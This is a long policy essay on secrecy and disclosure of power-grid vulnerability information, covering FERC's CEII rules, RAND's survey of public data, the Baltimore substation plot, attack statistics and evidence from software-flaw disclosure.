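| Nothing, and takes the route the defender expects | 0.6 |
| That there is a hidden roadblock, but not where | 0.35 |

In the bottom row, both sides do best by choosing a route at random, so they pick the same one half the time. The hidden roadblock loses half its extra effect but still catches three and a half times as many people as the visible one.

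Boyd reports a real case of the same effect. Visible steering locks send car thieves to the next car. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track a stolen car, reduced theft more broadly, because thieves knew some cars had it but couldn't tell which. The public can therefore know a defence exists without knowing where it is.

Secrecy protects a weakness only until an attacker finds it, whereas hardened equipment is still protected once its location is known. Keeping a weakness secret also reduces the public pressure on its owner to repair it. The locations of hardened equipment are therefore a better candidate for secrecy than the fact that a utility has hardened very little. But the same document often reveals both, since a list of the hardened substations also identifies the others. A utility could also use secrecy about its defences to conceal that it never built them.

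Because the standard interdiction models let the attacker see every defence, they can't settle how much secrecy is worth to a grid.

### Restraint instead of censorship

Boyd wants scientists, journalists and everyone else to treat restraint as a civic duty. Professional societies would promote it, the public would disapprove of people who ignored it, and the government would open formal channels for anyone to report a weakness privately. He does not want the government to ban publication, and he regards past wartime restrictions as politically unacceptable and technically impossible today.

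There are precedents for withholding information. American physicists held back results on nuclear fission during the Second World War. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers but kept back four volumes on sensitive negotiations. A medical journal agreed to withhold for twelve years the method used in a 1984 mass poisoning. Boyd has not always withheld such material himself. He admits in a note that he once co-wrote an article proposing several new terrorist plots, and his complaint about published scenarios, which appeared in a free online journal, quotes some of them at length.

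Boyd concedes that people had identified weaknesses in countless targets since 2001 and that terrorists had not exploited them. He answers that one spectacular attack could quickly overturn that record, so people should judge the danger in advance and not by recent experience. He has a point about rare disasters. If published information led to one catastrophic attack every ten years on average, a decade would still have a 37% chance of passing without one. But the chance of fifty years passing without one would be below 1%, and someone following Boyd's rule would still be just as restrained after those fifty years. Even a quiet decade is reasonable evidence that disclosures don't routinely lead to attacks.

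Another difficulty is that trying to suppress information can draw attention to it. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used public information and interviews with experts to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb is designed. The Progressive, the magazine planning to print his article, sent it to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication. It gave up only after another author, inspired by the case, published similar information elsewhere. By suing, the government implied that Morland had got something right. Hugh DeWitt, a government physicist, thought the article would have been "quickly forgotten" if the department had given its usual "no comment".

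In 2010, the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of a former intelligence officer's memoir. Dozens of advance copies had already gone out, so readers could compare them with the censored edition and see what the Pentagon wanted to hide. The censored edition topped Amazon's bestseller list.

Boyd accepts all this and takes it as a reason to prefer voluntary restraint. Such restraint works if an author stays silent before anyone knows there is something to hide, but it is much less reliable once other people know. No court was involved in the milk dispute, yet Detlefsen says the story reached more than 500 newspapers. The Washington Post ran a long article about Gorman's unpublished map. The public disapproval that Boyd hopes for would also draw attention to whatever it condemned.

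Biology journals have tried something like Boyd's remedy. Biologists call research that could also help an attacker "dual-use", and *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) treats work on power grid weaknesses as part of the same problem. In 2003 a group of leading editors agreed that they should modify or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit. But according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), US policy left a choice between publishing research in full and classifying it, and editors who received risky virus papers "almost always opted for full publication".

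Scientists sometimes withhold information voluntarily. In 2013 the discoverers of a new toxin asked to publish their findings without the data that would have made the toxin easiest to obtain, and the journal agreed. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) treats this as a sincere attempt to be responsible that may have increased the risk.

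## The case for restricted sharing and the US rules built on it

Since 2003, American energy regulators have had a middle option between full publication and classification, which the biology editors lacked. Under FERC's CEII rules, the agency gives sensitive grid details only to people who can show they need them and who promise in writing to protect them.

### Why access should follow need

A planner deciding whether to build a transmission line needs to know the capacity of the neighbours' lines, because power spreads over all of them. A company that wants to connect a solar farm and a researcher testing a new defence method need much the same data. A citizen who wants to know whether the grid is well protected mostly does not need it. Supporters of restricted sharing conclude that open publication gives attackers data that only engineers can put to good use, and that withholding the data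 from everyone deprives those engineers of it.

Even people who want stricter rules accept much of this. The Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), filed in June by six regional grid operators (ISOs and RTOs) and eight utilities, asks FERC to strengthen its protections. The petitioners concede that universities need timely access for research on security and reliability, and that excessive protection could hinder newcomers and innovation.

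Restricted sharing works only if FERC can tell engineers from attackers, and if the engineers then keep the material safe. The screening looks manageable, because in 2016 FERC was receiving only about 200 requests a year, few enough to check one by one. They came from utilities, pipeline companies, academics, landowners, public interest groups and others.

Keeping the material safe is harder. The petitioners say that in 2022 hackers broke into a large engineering firm that works on infrastructure across the country, and that the breach exposed transmission data and model files from various utility projects. The firm reportedly contained the breach, but it is the kind of recipient that a need-based rule would approve. Attackers who could not pass the screening can steal the material from a recipient who did, so the risk of theft grows with each new recipient.

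### From a takedown to a statute

On October 11, 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, FERC announced that it was reconsidering public access to documents that anyone had been able to read. According to FERC's summary of its orders, the documents it removed from public view included oversized maps with the specifications of licensed energy facilities. People who still needed them had to apply under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law that lets anyone request government records. This worked poorly for engineers because the act's exemptions let FERC withhold most of the material, and the act offers no way to give a record to one person on condition that nobody else sees it.

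FERC created that missing route in February 2003 with Order 630. The order defined critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), set up an application process and put a CEII Coordinator in charge. FERC issued half a dozen more orders by the end of 2007, and several made legitimate access easier. Owners could get information about their own facilities with less trouble, and landowners could see the detailed route of a project that crossed their property. FERC also stopped asking for social security numbers, and asked for a date of birth only when it needed one. But from 2006 it required people to send a signed nondisclosure agreement with their request.

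Congress gave the system a firmer legal basis in December 2015, after a 2013 FERC study of critical substations leaked to the press. Section 61003 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act required FERC to set criteria for designating information, prohibit its unauthorised disclosure, ensure sanctions for officials who deliberately disclosed it, and help governments and the industry share it voluntarily.

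Congress also exempted the information from FOIA by statute and barred state, local and tribal authorities from releasing it under their own disclosure laws, neither of which FERC could do alone. Until then, FERC had tried to prevent disclosure by the states by having their agencies sign nondisclosure agreements.

FERC carried out these instructions in November 2016 in Order 833, published as FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016). The act's term was critical *electric* infrastructure information, but FERC's older category also covered gas and other energy. An association of public power companies wanted separate procedures for the two. FERC kept one procedure for both because Congress had expressly included the older category in the new one. It called the combined category "critical energy/electric infrastructure information", which kept the initials CEII.

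The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, asked FERC to reconsider. FERC refused in Order 833-A in 2018 but clarified several points, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Clarifies CEII Rules, Denies Rehearing*.

The 2015 act also let the Secretary of Energy designate information, and the Energy Department published its own procedures in the Federal Register (2020). The department uses FERC's criteria, but it expected to receive nearly all its material voluntarily, whereas electricity companies have to file many documents with FERC. The department can therefore agree with a company on what to submit, and often designate the information before the company submits it.

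Three advocacy groups, Earthjustice, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Public Citizen, argued that Congress had given only FERC the power to establish criteria and procedures. They also objected that the department had met industry representatives in February 2018, before publishing its proposal. The department replied that it had adopted FERC's criteria and was free to choose its own procedures, that it had published a summary of the meeting, and that the public had 60 days to comment. That is a reasonable answer on the legal point, but the companies supplying the information still got to discuss the rules before their critics did.

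Very little has changed since. In October 2025, FERC attached conditional expiry dates to some of its regulations to comply with an executive order on cutting red tape. FERC's *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled "Zero-Based Budgeting To Unleash American Energy"* (2025) lists Part 375, which contains the coordinator's powers, among the affected parts, but not Part 388, which contains the CEII rule. The coordinator's powers nevertheless had no expiry date in August 2026, according to *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

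### What counts as CEII

The rule itself is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020). Under the older definition, which still applies, information qualifies if it consists of specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed critical infrastructure, and if it also

- gives details about the production, transport or distribution of energy;
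- could be useful to someone planning an attack;
- falls under an exemption from FOIA;
- does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

Infrastructure counts as critical if losing it would harm security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition is broad, since losing almost any large substation would do some harm to the economy. The 2015 definition overlaps with it, covering unclassified information about critical parts of the high-voltage grid if FERC or the Energy Department has designated that information.

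The exclusion for general location is sensible, because FERC can't hide a substation that people drive past every day. In Order 833, it made an exception for names and locations the public doesn't already know. FERC gives the example of transformers, since people probably know where a working one is but may not know where a company stores its spare. A spare is a kind of defence, so keeping its location secret doesn't hide a weakness.

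The definition fits the four layers of a grid vulnerability study fairly well. An attacker-defender formula does not qualify, because it does not describe any particular facility. Detailed data on a real network usually would, as would an account of the network's defences. A ranked list of real substations is clearly vulnerability information, even if every location on it is public.

A published paper that draws on restricted data is harder to classify. Under FERC's Order 833, an analysis based on CEII counts as CEII only if it contains the protected information or could reasonably be expected to reveal it. A researcher can therefore publish average results from a real grid, as Hines and colleagues did.

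The rule applies only to information that FERC or the Energy Department generated or received, not to publishing in general, and only those two bodies can designate such information. A utility that has given FERC a document can still share its own copy with anyone. Sean Gorman's map of fibre-optic cables would have fallen outside the rule as long as he put it together himself and didn't send it to either body.

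### One request, step by step

Suppose Maria Lind, a fictional university engineer, has written a program that plans grid defences. It works on small test networks, and she wants to try it on a real regional grid. A utility has filed the data she needs with FERC and marked them as CEII.

Her route depends on who she is.

| Person asking | What they need to provide |
|---|---|
| Owner or operator, about its own facility | No formal request; FERC staff can supply most of it directly |
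| Federal employee, for official work | A signed promise that the agency will protect the information |
| Landowner near a project, for detailed route maps | Proof of a property interest, but no nondisclosure agreement |
| Participant in a FERC proceeding | A signed protective agreement, sent to whoever filed the document |
| Anyone else | A full request to the CEII Coordinator |

Lind belongs in the bottom row. She sends a signed request with her contact details, any other names she has used, and the name of anyone she is acting for. She also signs a nondisclosure agreement and a statement that the request is accurate. The coordinator can ask for her date and place of birth.

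The most important part is the statement of need. Lind has to explain how much her work depends on the data, why she can't do it without them, and whether other available information would serve the same purpose. She must also say how long she needs the data, whether the need is urgent, and whether the data are for a particular FERC proceeding. The question about alternatives could be awkward, because researchers can now download realistic artificial grids. She answers that she has already used one and wants to know whether her method also works on a real network, with its irregularities.

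The coordinator notifies the utility of the request and gives it at least five business days to comment. The utility might object that Lind's computers are not secure enough. The coordinator first decides whether the data are CEII. If they are, the coordinator weighs Lind's need for them against their sensitivity and considers whether she is able and willing to protect them. The coordinator can attach conditions, such as keeping the file on a machine with no internet connection. If the coordinator decides to release the data over the utility's objections, the utility gets a reply to those objections and at least five more business days' notice. The utility can challenge the release in federal court.

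FERC tries to answer within the time limits that apply to FOIA requests. If it denies Lind's request, she has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's General Counsel, who normally has another 20 to decide. After that, Lind can go to court.

If she succeeds, the agreement lets her use the data only for the purpose she gave. She must store them securely, return or destroy them if FERC asks, and promptly report any unauthorised disclosure. FERC may audit her. She can discuss the data only with other authorised recipients, so her doctoral students can't see them unless they sign too. If she applied on behalf of her university, she can add students during the following year, and the utility again has five business days to object.

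This procedure is workable for a patient academic with a well-defined project. It suits exploratory research less well, because Lind has to explain what she needs the data for before she has seen them. It also makes her paper harder to check, because a reviewer who wants to rerun her program on the same grid would have to apply separately. FERC also offers a special agreement for journalists, but a journalist who signs it can verify a story without being free to print the details.

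### Secrecy by default

The coordinator examined Lind's file because she asked for it, but most files are never examined. In 2016, companies were sending FERC more than 7,000 documents a year marked as CEII, and FERC keeps such documents non-public without first checking whether they qualify. With about 200 requests a year, each request would have to cover about 35 documents for the coordinator to keep up with the new filings.

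Under the 2015 act, a designation lasts no more than five years unless FERC or the Energy Department renews it, but its expiry does not automatically make the material public. FERC continues to treat the material as non-public until the coordinator decides otherwise, and people who have signed an agreement must go on protecting it.

FERC argues that checking 7,000 documents on arrival would take too much staff time, and that anyone who doubts a label can trigger a review by requesting the document. The workload argument is fair. The second argument is less convincing, because an outsider has to guess from a brief catalogue entry whether a hidden document is worth requesting. A hydropower reform group wanted fuller public descriptions, which would have been an easy improvement, but FERC left the matter to its filing guidelines.

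FERC resisted more extreme requests. Pipeline companies wanted designations to last for the life of a pipeline, and other trade groups wanted automatic renewal. Industry associations also asked FERC to presume that all information about compliance with the grid's reliability standards was CEII. FERC called this "unduly broad" because it could protect infrastructure information that was not critical. Companies must also mark the pages or passages they consider sensitive and, as far as practicable, file a public version with only those parts removed.

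The sanctions apply mainly to officials. A FERC employee who knowingly discloses CEII without permission can lose their job and may face prosecution. FERC refers commissioners who do so to the Energy Department's Inspector General, who can investigate independently. For outside recipients, FERC rejected proposed penalties of up to $1 million a day and relied on the civil sanctions already in its nondisclosure agreement. The agreement in use by 2026 also includes a warning of criminal sanctions, and recipients who break it may lose the right to appear before FERC. The rule lists no sanction for a journalist who receives a leaked document and hasn't signed an agreement.

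The 2026 petitioners think these protections are too weak, and they have a good point about coverage. FERC's rule applies to documents the government holds, but grid operators, developers and consultants constantly exchange the same data with one another. New York's grid operator alone handles between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year, far more than FERC did in 2016. A model of one region's power flows also contains details of its neighbours, so someone who faces strict conditions in one region may be able to get the same data more easily from a neighbouring one.

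They propose standard agreements for the whole industry and want recipients to confirm that they have put specific security measures in place. One of their reasons is artificial intelligence. They worry about tools that can defeat strong computer security, and about attackers using advanced analysis to combine many leaks that look harmless on their own. The second worry is a version of the aggregation problem in which software does work that once took skilled people.

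They also propose that requesters apply first to the relevant grid operator or transmission company, with FERC acting more like an appeal body. That might save time for an engineer connecting a solar farm, but they don't discuss the drawback for critics. Someone investigating a utility's security would first have to ask the utility, or an organisation that works closely with it, for permission to see the evidence.

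### A report five years late

The most frequently cited harm from secrecy about the grid came from a classification decision by the Department of Homeland Security, not from the CEII rules. The department had commissioned a study of terrorism and the grid from the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. The Council finished *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* in 2007, and the department classified the whole report. The Council believed the text contained no restricted information. It asked for the guidance behind the decision but did not receive it, and in 2010 it requested a new review. The department cleared the report, except for a few pages, in August 2012, and the Council published it that November.

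The report was largely about protection and recovery. One of its main recommendations was to stockpile transportable spare transformers, because large transformers are hard to replace quickly. This advice was for utilities, state regulators and legislators, most of whom could not read the report for five years.

Officials were apparently right that the manuscript contained something sensitive, since several pages stayed classified in 2012. Some progress also continued despite the secrecy. The department and its industry partners were testing a transportable transformer in Texas by early 2012. But removing a few pages would have protected the sensitive passages in 2007 just as well as it did in 2012. The delay is therefore strong evidence against classifying a whole document because of a small part of it, but weaker evidence against restricted sharing. Under the CEII rules, a state regulator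 could at least have requested access with a form and appealed the decision, with a deadline for the appeal.

### The names of the violators

The CEII rules have directly caused a different gap in public knowledge. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's mandatory security standards and penalises companies that break them, under FERC's supervision. For about a decade it published its penalty notices in these cases with the company's name removed. In January 2019, for example, it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations. Readers could learn a fair amount about what had gone wrong, but not which company was responsible.

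As more people filed FOIA requests for the names, staff at FERC and NERC proposed a change in a joint white paper in August 2019. They would publish the company's name, the standards it had broken and the size of the penalty, but keep the technical details secret. Many companies objected, and the staff dropped the proposal in a second white paper in September 2020. Instead, NERC would submit the entire notice as CEII and stop publishing even the version without the name.

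Their security argument deserves some weight. A public penalty could point attackers to a company with poor defences, and a company that has broken many rules may have other undiscovered weaknesses. The old notices were also a problem because a careful reader could sometimes combine the details to identify the company.

Still, the 2019 proposal looks like the better policy, at least once a company has repaired the violation. Attackers can learn very little about how to get in from a company's name and penalty, but customers, investors and local politicians can learn a good deal, particularly if the same company keeps reappearing. They can then apply the kind of public pressure Donohue had in mind without anyone publishing a weakness. The 2020 decision is also hard to reconcile with Order 833, in which FERC had refused to presume that compliance information was CEII. The new practice applied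 only to violations of the security standards, but within that field it produced much the same blanket secrecy.

### Artificial grids

Researchers can rarely publish data about a real grid, so they get around part of the problem by building synthetic ones. Adam Birchfield, Thomas Overbye and colleagues at Texas A&M University and elsewhere developed one of the best-known methods, with funding from the Energy Department's research agency ARPA-E.

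The researchers begin with public information about where people live and where power stations are. A program places invented substations to serve that population, connects them with invented lines, and adjusts the result until the power flows are physically realistic. The researchers then compare the network with real grids on statistical measures, such as how many lines meet at a typical substation and how heavily the lines are loaded. These invented networks range from small teaching examples to one of about 70,000 buses spread over the eastern United States.

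Research on these networks is easier to check than research on the restricted data, because anyone can download a network, rerun a published calculation and find mistakes in it. A researcher can even publish the full list of the most damaging failures, because the components on it don't exist.

The main limitation is that a synthetic grid can't tell a utility which of its own substations to protect, though it can show whether an algorithm is fast or whether one way of planning defences usually beats another. Even general conclusions may not carry over to real grids. A synthetic network resembles a real one in the features its designers chose to measure, but the worst attack may depend on an odd local arrangement they didn't measure. The worst cases that Chio and colleagues found often changed with the modelled physics, so they probably depend on the network too.

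Synthetic grids also don't remove the need for restricted sharing, because somebody has to see real grids to know which statistics a synthetic one should match. A small group with access can work out and publish those statistics, which everyone else can then use for open research.

### Common weaknesses without locations

The Energy Department had used a similar approach for weaknesses found in real equipment. Its National SCADA Test Bed, a programme based partly at Idaho National Laboratory, examined the computer systems that control power grids and other energy networks. Vendors and utilities let researchers look for flaws on the understanding that individual reports would stay confidential.

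In 2010 the laboratory published *NSTB Assessments Summary Report: Common Industrial Control System Cyber Security Weaknesses*. The researchers reviewed years of confidential assessments, grouped the flaws by type, and described the recurring ones and how to fix them. They did not identify the products or companies. Many of the flaws were ordinary, such as out-of-date software and poor password handling.

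An attacker could also read the report and learn what kinds of mistakes to look for. But people who break into computers already knew most of those kinds, and the attacker would still not know who had made which mistake, whereas a utility engineer could check the control room. The method depends on the flaw being common. If only one company has it, describing the flaw may identify the company, and other utilities have little to gain from reading about it.

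## Whether public information helped attackers

Restricting access to a grid study reduces risk only if an attacker would otherwise have used the study. Brown and colleagues thought that public sources often contained everything an attacker needed, in which case secrecy denies attackers little. Boyd thought that published studies save attackers work they might never have finished. Nobody has directly measured which is true of the grid. The evidence consists of a survey of what the US government had online in the early 2000s, the court records of a plot near Baltimore, federal counts of incidents, and some research on software flaws.

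### RAND's survey of public data

After the September 11 attacks, federal agencies had to decide quickly, with little guidance, which maps and databases to take offline. The government's mapping and imagery intelligence agency and the US Geological Survey asked RAND, an American research organisation, how much of this material could help an attacker. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) summarises RAND's answer.

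Baker and colleagues imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks, estimated the damage, and worked out what the attackers would have to know. To choose a target, attackers need to know what exists and where it is, and that information is abundant. To plan the attack, they need to know the site's layout, weaknesses and current security, which public sources rarely provide. The researchers expected attackers to get those details by watching the site, reading textbooks and trade journals, or talking to people who knew that type of facility.

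The team then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices that published geospatial information, meaning maps, satellite images and other data tied to a place. From these it picked 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive information, and assessed each one.

| Judgement | Share of the 629 datasets | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Under 6% | 37 |
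| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | Under 1% | 6 |
| Essential to an attack | None | 0 |

The team also searched over 2,000 non-federal websites and sampled more than 300 alternative sources, including companies, universities, state governments and private citizens. These sources often had the same information or better. Because the researchers had picked suspicious-looking federal datasets, the share of all federal data that would help an attacker is probably even lower than the share in their sample.

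This result is weaker evidence against secrecy than it seems, because agencies had already withdrawn the few datasets that were both useful and unique, or put them behind passwords. It is equally consistent with officials having hidden the right ones.

The full version of RAND's study also excluded anything the government was already withholding under the Freedom of Information Act for security reasons, which would cover the grid documents FERC was protecting as CEII. The study is therefore good evidence that most of the maps left in public view were not worth hiding, but it can't show whether the hidden grid data would have helped attackers. It also didn't consider what attackers could learn by combining sources. RAND declined to conclude either that public federal data gave attackers a special benefit or that they gave none.

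### Three filters

RAND turned its method into three tests, which an official applies in order:

- **Usefulness:** would the information help someone choose a target, find it or plan an attack?
- **Uniqueness:** could an attacker easily get it from another source, or by looking at the site?
- **Social benefit and cost:** would the gain in security from restricting it outweigh the loss to everyone else who uses it?

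Information can stay public unless it is both useful to an attacker and hard to get elsewhere, in which case it needs the third test. The location of a substation beside a public road is useful, but anyone driving past can see it, so there is no point in restricting it. A ranked list of a region's critical substations is useful and, if it rests on restricted data, probably unique. It would do badly on the third test because few members of the public have any use for it. RAND said that hiding locations would rarely hinder an attacker, but it made an exception for data of this kind, which reveals a weakness that is not obvious, such as a choke point in a major power grid.

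The third filter is the hardest to apply. Boat crews need accurate charts, emergency services need current maps, and people who live near a pipeline need to know where it is. But nobody had produced an accepted estimate of the value of public access to such data, so officials had to guess at both its benefits and its security risks.

The uniqueness test works properly only if someone can consider all the copies of a piece of information together. If three agencies publish the same sensitive map, each can truthfully say that taking down its own copy would achieve nothing, so the map stays up. The test's result also changes over time, since a dataset that was unique in 2004 may now have a free substitute made by volunteers.

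The main limitation of RAND's study is that its analysts judged what information would be useful to attackers without observing any. They assumed an adaptable attacker who wanted reliable, current information and would change the target or the method if some of it was missing. That assumption is sensible for defence planning but may not describe the people who attack substations.

### The Baltimore plot

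The Baltimore case has an unusually detailed record of what two would-be attackers used. Brandon Russell, founder of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, recruited Sarah Beth Clendaniel, who lived in Maryland, to attack five substations around the city. They hoped to hasten the collapse of society, an aim known as accelerationism. They discussed the plan with an FBI informant, and agents arrested them in February 2023 before they could carry it out.

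Clendaniel pleaded guilty and received 18 years in prison. A jury convicted Russell in February 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years that August, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to 20 Years for Conspiring to Destroy Baltimore Region Power Grid*. Prosecutors put the intended loss at more than $75 million. Gorman reported for Reuters that Russell's lawyer said he would appeal over what he considered unlawful warrantless surveillance.

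Both plotters used a public online map of infrastructure that volunteers had compiled. Clendaniel sent the informant five links to it, one for each substation. The CEII rules did not apply to this map or to Gorman's map of fibre-optic cables. The online map probably saved Clendaniel some time, but she lived in the area and could have driven around looking for substations, so under RAND's filters it would be useful but not unique.

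Russell, one of the plotters, also told the informant that a small number of attacks could produce a "cascading failure", which sounds as though it came from a grid study. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Woman Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Destroy the Baltimore Region Power Grid* adds that he discussed how "it has been studied". Read alone, that phrase suggests that he had found published research on the subject.

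*Criminal Complaint* (Straub, 2023), the FBI affidavit that sets out the conversations, makes this less clear. The informant had said that some recent attacks elsewhere had little effect, and wanted this one done properly. Russell replied, "Yea, it has been studied", and told the informant not to worry. When the informant asked whether he meant these five sites, Russell said to look at the map. He may have meant that researchers had studied attacks on grids, or only that he and Clendaniel had studied their targets.

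Straub reports that Russell sent the informant the Wikipedia article on cascading failure, a YouTube video about an earlier substation attack, and a recommendation to read a white supremacist publication. None of these is a technical source such as an interdiction study. When the informant asked Clendaniel whether the plan would cause a cascading failure, she answered, "Yes . . . probably". Someone who had run an attacker-defender model, or read the results of one for that region, could have given a more definite answer.

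This supports RAND's distinction between locating a target and planning an attack. The plotters found locations easily and intended to inspect some sites in person, as RAND would have predicted, though they started with a map. But they had no apparent way to work out which combination of substations mattered most, which a study of the real grid would have shown. Secrecy may have kept that knowledge from them, but it is also possible that they never looked for it or would not have understood it.

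The case is poor evidence about more capable attackers. The informant had been in contact with Russell since at least June 2022, and more careful people would probably have left much less of a record. A foreign military planning an attack on the grid would not tell strangers what it had read, and it would have the resources to do its own analysis.

### What extremists pass around

Other extremist material is similar. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Leaked Chats, Documents Show Atomwaffen Founder's Path to Terror Plot* (2023) identifies Russell as the person behind several accounts in private chat groups, where he shared public infrastructure maps in July 2022. He also circulated four extremist publications. One encourages attacks on infrastructure in 47 of its 261 pages. Another, which the Southern Poverty Law Center believes is the publication he recommended to the informant, devotes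 one of its 14 pages to the power grid, and that page contains incitement and nothing close to an optimisation model.

The closest thing to a citation of a grid study comes from an Instagram account. MEMRI's *Neo-Nazis and Accelerationists Promote Sabotaging Power Substations, Water Treatment* reports that the user posted graphics encouraging sabotage, including one claiming that losing a handful of substations could black out the whole country. That was the main finding of the FERC study that leaked to the press in 2014. The user got a slogan from it, with no indication of which substations or why. Still, a potential attacker could learn from the slogan that a small attack might be enough, and Boyd argued, in discussing al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons, that this kind of publicity can direct attention to a method.

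Talking Points Memo's *Aspiring Right-Wing Terrorists Are Targeting The Power Grid Amid Rise In Accelerationist Extremism* describes a more worrying document, a magazine that gave the precise locations of what it called the country's most critically important substations. If somebody copied the list from a restricted analysis, it would be the best evidence yet that leaks reach people who want to use them. But somebody may have picked large substations off a public map, in which case the list adds little to the map and may be wrong.

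Attackers also learn from each other. Humpal (2026) says in *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* that an unsolved 2013 attack on a California substation became a template for later ones. Unlike a theoretical paper, news of an attack gives others a method that somebody has already tried.

There is decent evidence that extremists use public maps, news reports and their own propaganda, but very little evidence that they read academic work on interdiction. This should reassure anyone deciding whether to publish an algorithm. It is less reassuring about ranked lists, because those have mostly not been available.

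### Why the attack counts can't decide it

One possible source of evidence is the number of attacks. Utilities must report certain emergencies to the Energy Department on Form OE-417, and the department publishes the reports going back to 2000 in its *Electric Disturbance Events (OE-417) Annual Summaries*. The press and advocacy groups have counted the deliberate or suspicious incidents.

| Year | Incidents | Who counted |
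|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | Southern Poverty Law Center |
| 2019 | 81 | Southern Poverty Law Center |
| 2020 | 96 | Southern Poverty Law Center |
| 2021 | 97 | Southern Poverty Law Center |
| 2022 | 163 | Southern Poverty Law Center |
| 2023 | 185 | Morehouse |

The final row comes from Morehouse (2024), *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid*, and may use a slightly different definition. The count for 2021 also varies by source: WSOC-TV, a television station in North Carolina, gives 91 incidents instead of 97.

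The number of reported incidents more than tripled in five years, and the CEII rules were in force the whole time. Most of these incidents had nothing to do with secret information, so the increase doesn't show that secrecy failed. Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023) breaks down the 163 reports from 2022 into 80 acts of vandalism, 57 cases of suspicious activity, 25 physical attacks and one act of sabotage. Suspicious activity can mean that someone took photographs, and people can photograph a substation or steal copper from it without a vulnerability study.

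The categories aren't reliable either. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers. WSOC-TV found that the utility had reported it as vandalism, so a researcher counting only "physical attacks" would miss one of the year's most serious incidents.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. In *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, shows reports there rising from 107 in 2023 to 220 in 2024. It attributes the rise largely to one organisation that reported many more minor incidents. Chinthavali and Tansakul (2024) warn of the same problem more generally in *Feedback on the Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report, OE-417*. Companies file the forms within hours, often with errors or blanks, and nobody has to correct them after an investigation. The U.S.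 Department of Energy has since changed the form's categories, which makes years even harder to compare.

A separate industry system gives a better sense of severity. NRECA, the association of electricity cooperatives, reports in its *2024 Threat Intelligence Year In Review* that power companies shared more than 4,500 physical security incidents with the industry's information centre in 2024, and that fewer than 3% had any impact. A rise in incidents without impact would be a nuisance and an expense, but it would be almost no evidence of whether attackers knew which sites were critical.

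Even a perfect count of attacks would be the wrong measure of the CEII rules, which are meant to keep attackers from choosing targets well, not to stop people from shooting at transformers. If there would be 100 attacks a year without secrecy, ten of them well planned, and 160 with secrecy, two of them well planned, the count would be 60% higher with secrecy even though the attacks the rules are meant to prevent would be 80% lower.

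Longer records can easily support opposite conclusions from the same data. Humpal catalogued 194 attacks and foiled plots by American extremists against infrastructure and related businesses from 1970 to mid-2025.

| Period | Environmental and animal-rights extremists | Far-right extremists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1980s | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| 1990s | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| 2000s | 45 | 1 | 46 |
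| 2010s | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 2020 to mid-2025 | 7 | 31 | 38 |

Neither the fall in total incidents nor the rise in far-right ones has much to do with FERC's CEII rules, which date from 2003, though defenders of the rules could cite the first and opponents the second. The total fell from 63 in the 1990s to 24 in the 2010s. Many of the earlier incidents were arsons at places like laboratories and car dealerships, and these declined after the FBI broke up the main network of arsonists. Far-right incidents rose from one in the 2000s to 31 since 2020, probably because of a change in ideology. Krill and Clifford think accelerationist doctrine likely increased the risk to the energy sector especially (*Violent Extremism Attack Plots Against Critical Infrastructure in the United States*, 2022). Foiled plots from recent decades are also much better documented than those from the 1970s.

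Attackers' choice of targets is a little more informative than the number of attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* (2023) notes that the substations attacked in North Carolina, and four others attacked in Washington state later that month, belonged to local distribution systems, and that the damage did not spread to the transmission network. This is what one would expect if the attackers did not know which sites were critical, but they may instead have chosen these substations because they had little physical security and were easy to attack. The Washington attacks were also allegedly part of a burglary scheme. Burglars would have had no reason to want a regional blackout, so one cannot infer from their targets whether they knew which sites were critical.

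### What happens when software flaws are published

Software security has much better data because attacks on computers are frequent and programs can record them automatically. Companies also release fixes, called patches, on dates that researchers can check. Researchers can therefore study separately whether publishing a flaw leads to more attacks and whether it speeds up the patch.

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied attacks using honeypots, which are computers that researchers connect to the internet to record attacks on them. They compared attacks on flaws that were still secret, public but unpatched, and public and patched. Secrecy did not protect everybody, because attackers were already exploiting some secret flaws. But attacks jumped when a company released a patch for a previously unknown flaw, presumably because attackers could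 find the flaw by studying the patch, which many users had not yet installed.

Arora, Telang and colleagues compared how quickly companies released patches before and after a flaw became public, and found that publication made companies noticeably faster. This is better evidence for Donohue's claim about public pressure than any she offered, although it comes from a different industry.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, searched old records from customers' computers for malicious files that exploited flaws that had since become public. They found attacks that had happened before the flaws were announced. Some had continued undiscovered for months, usually against few victims. After a flaw was announced, the number of attacks rose steeply as many more attackers began using it.

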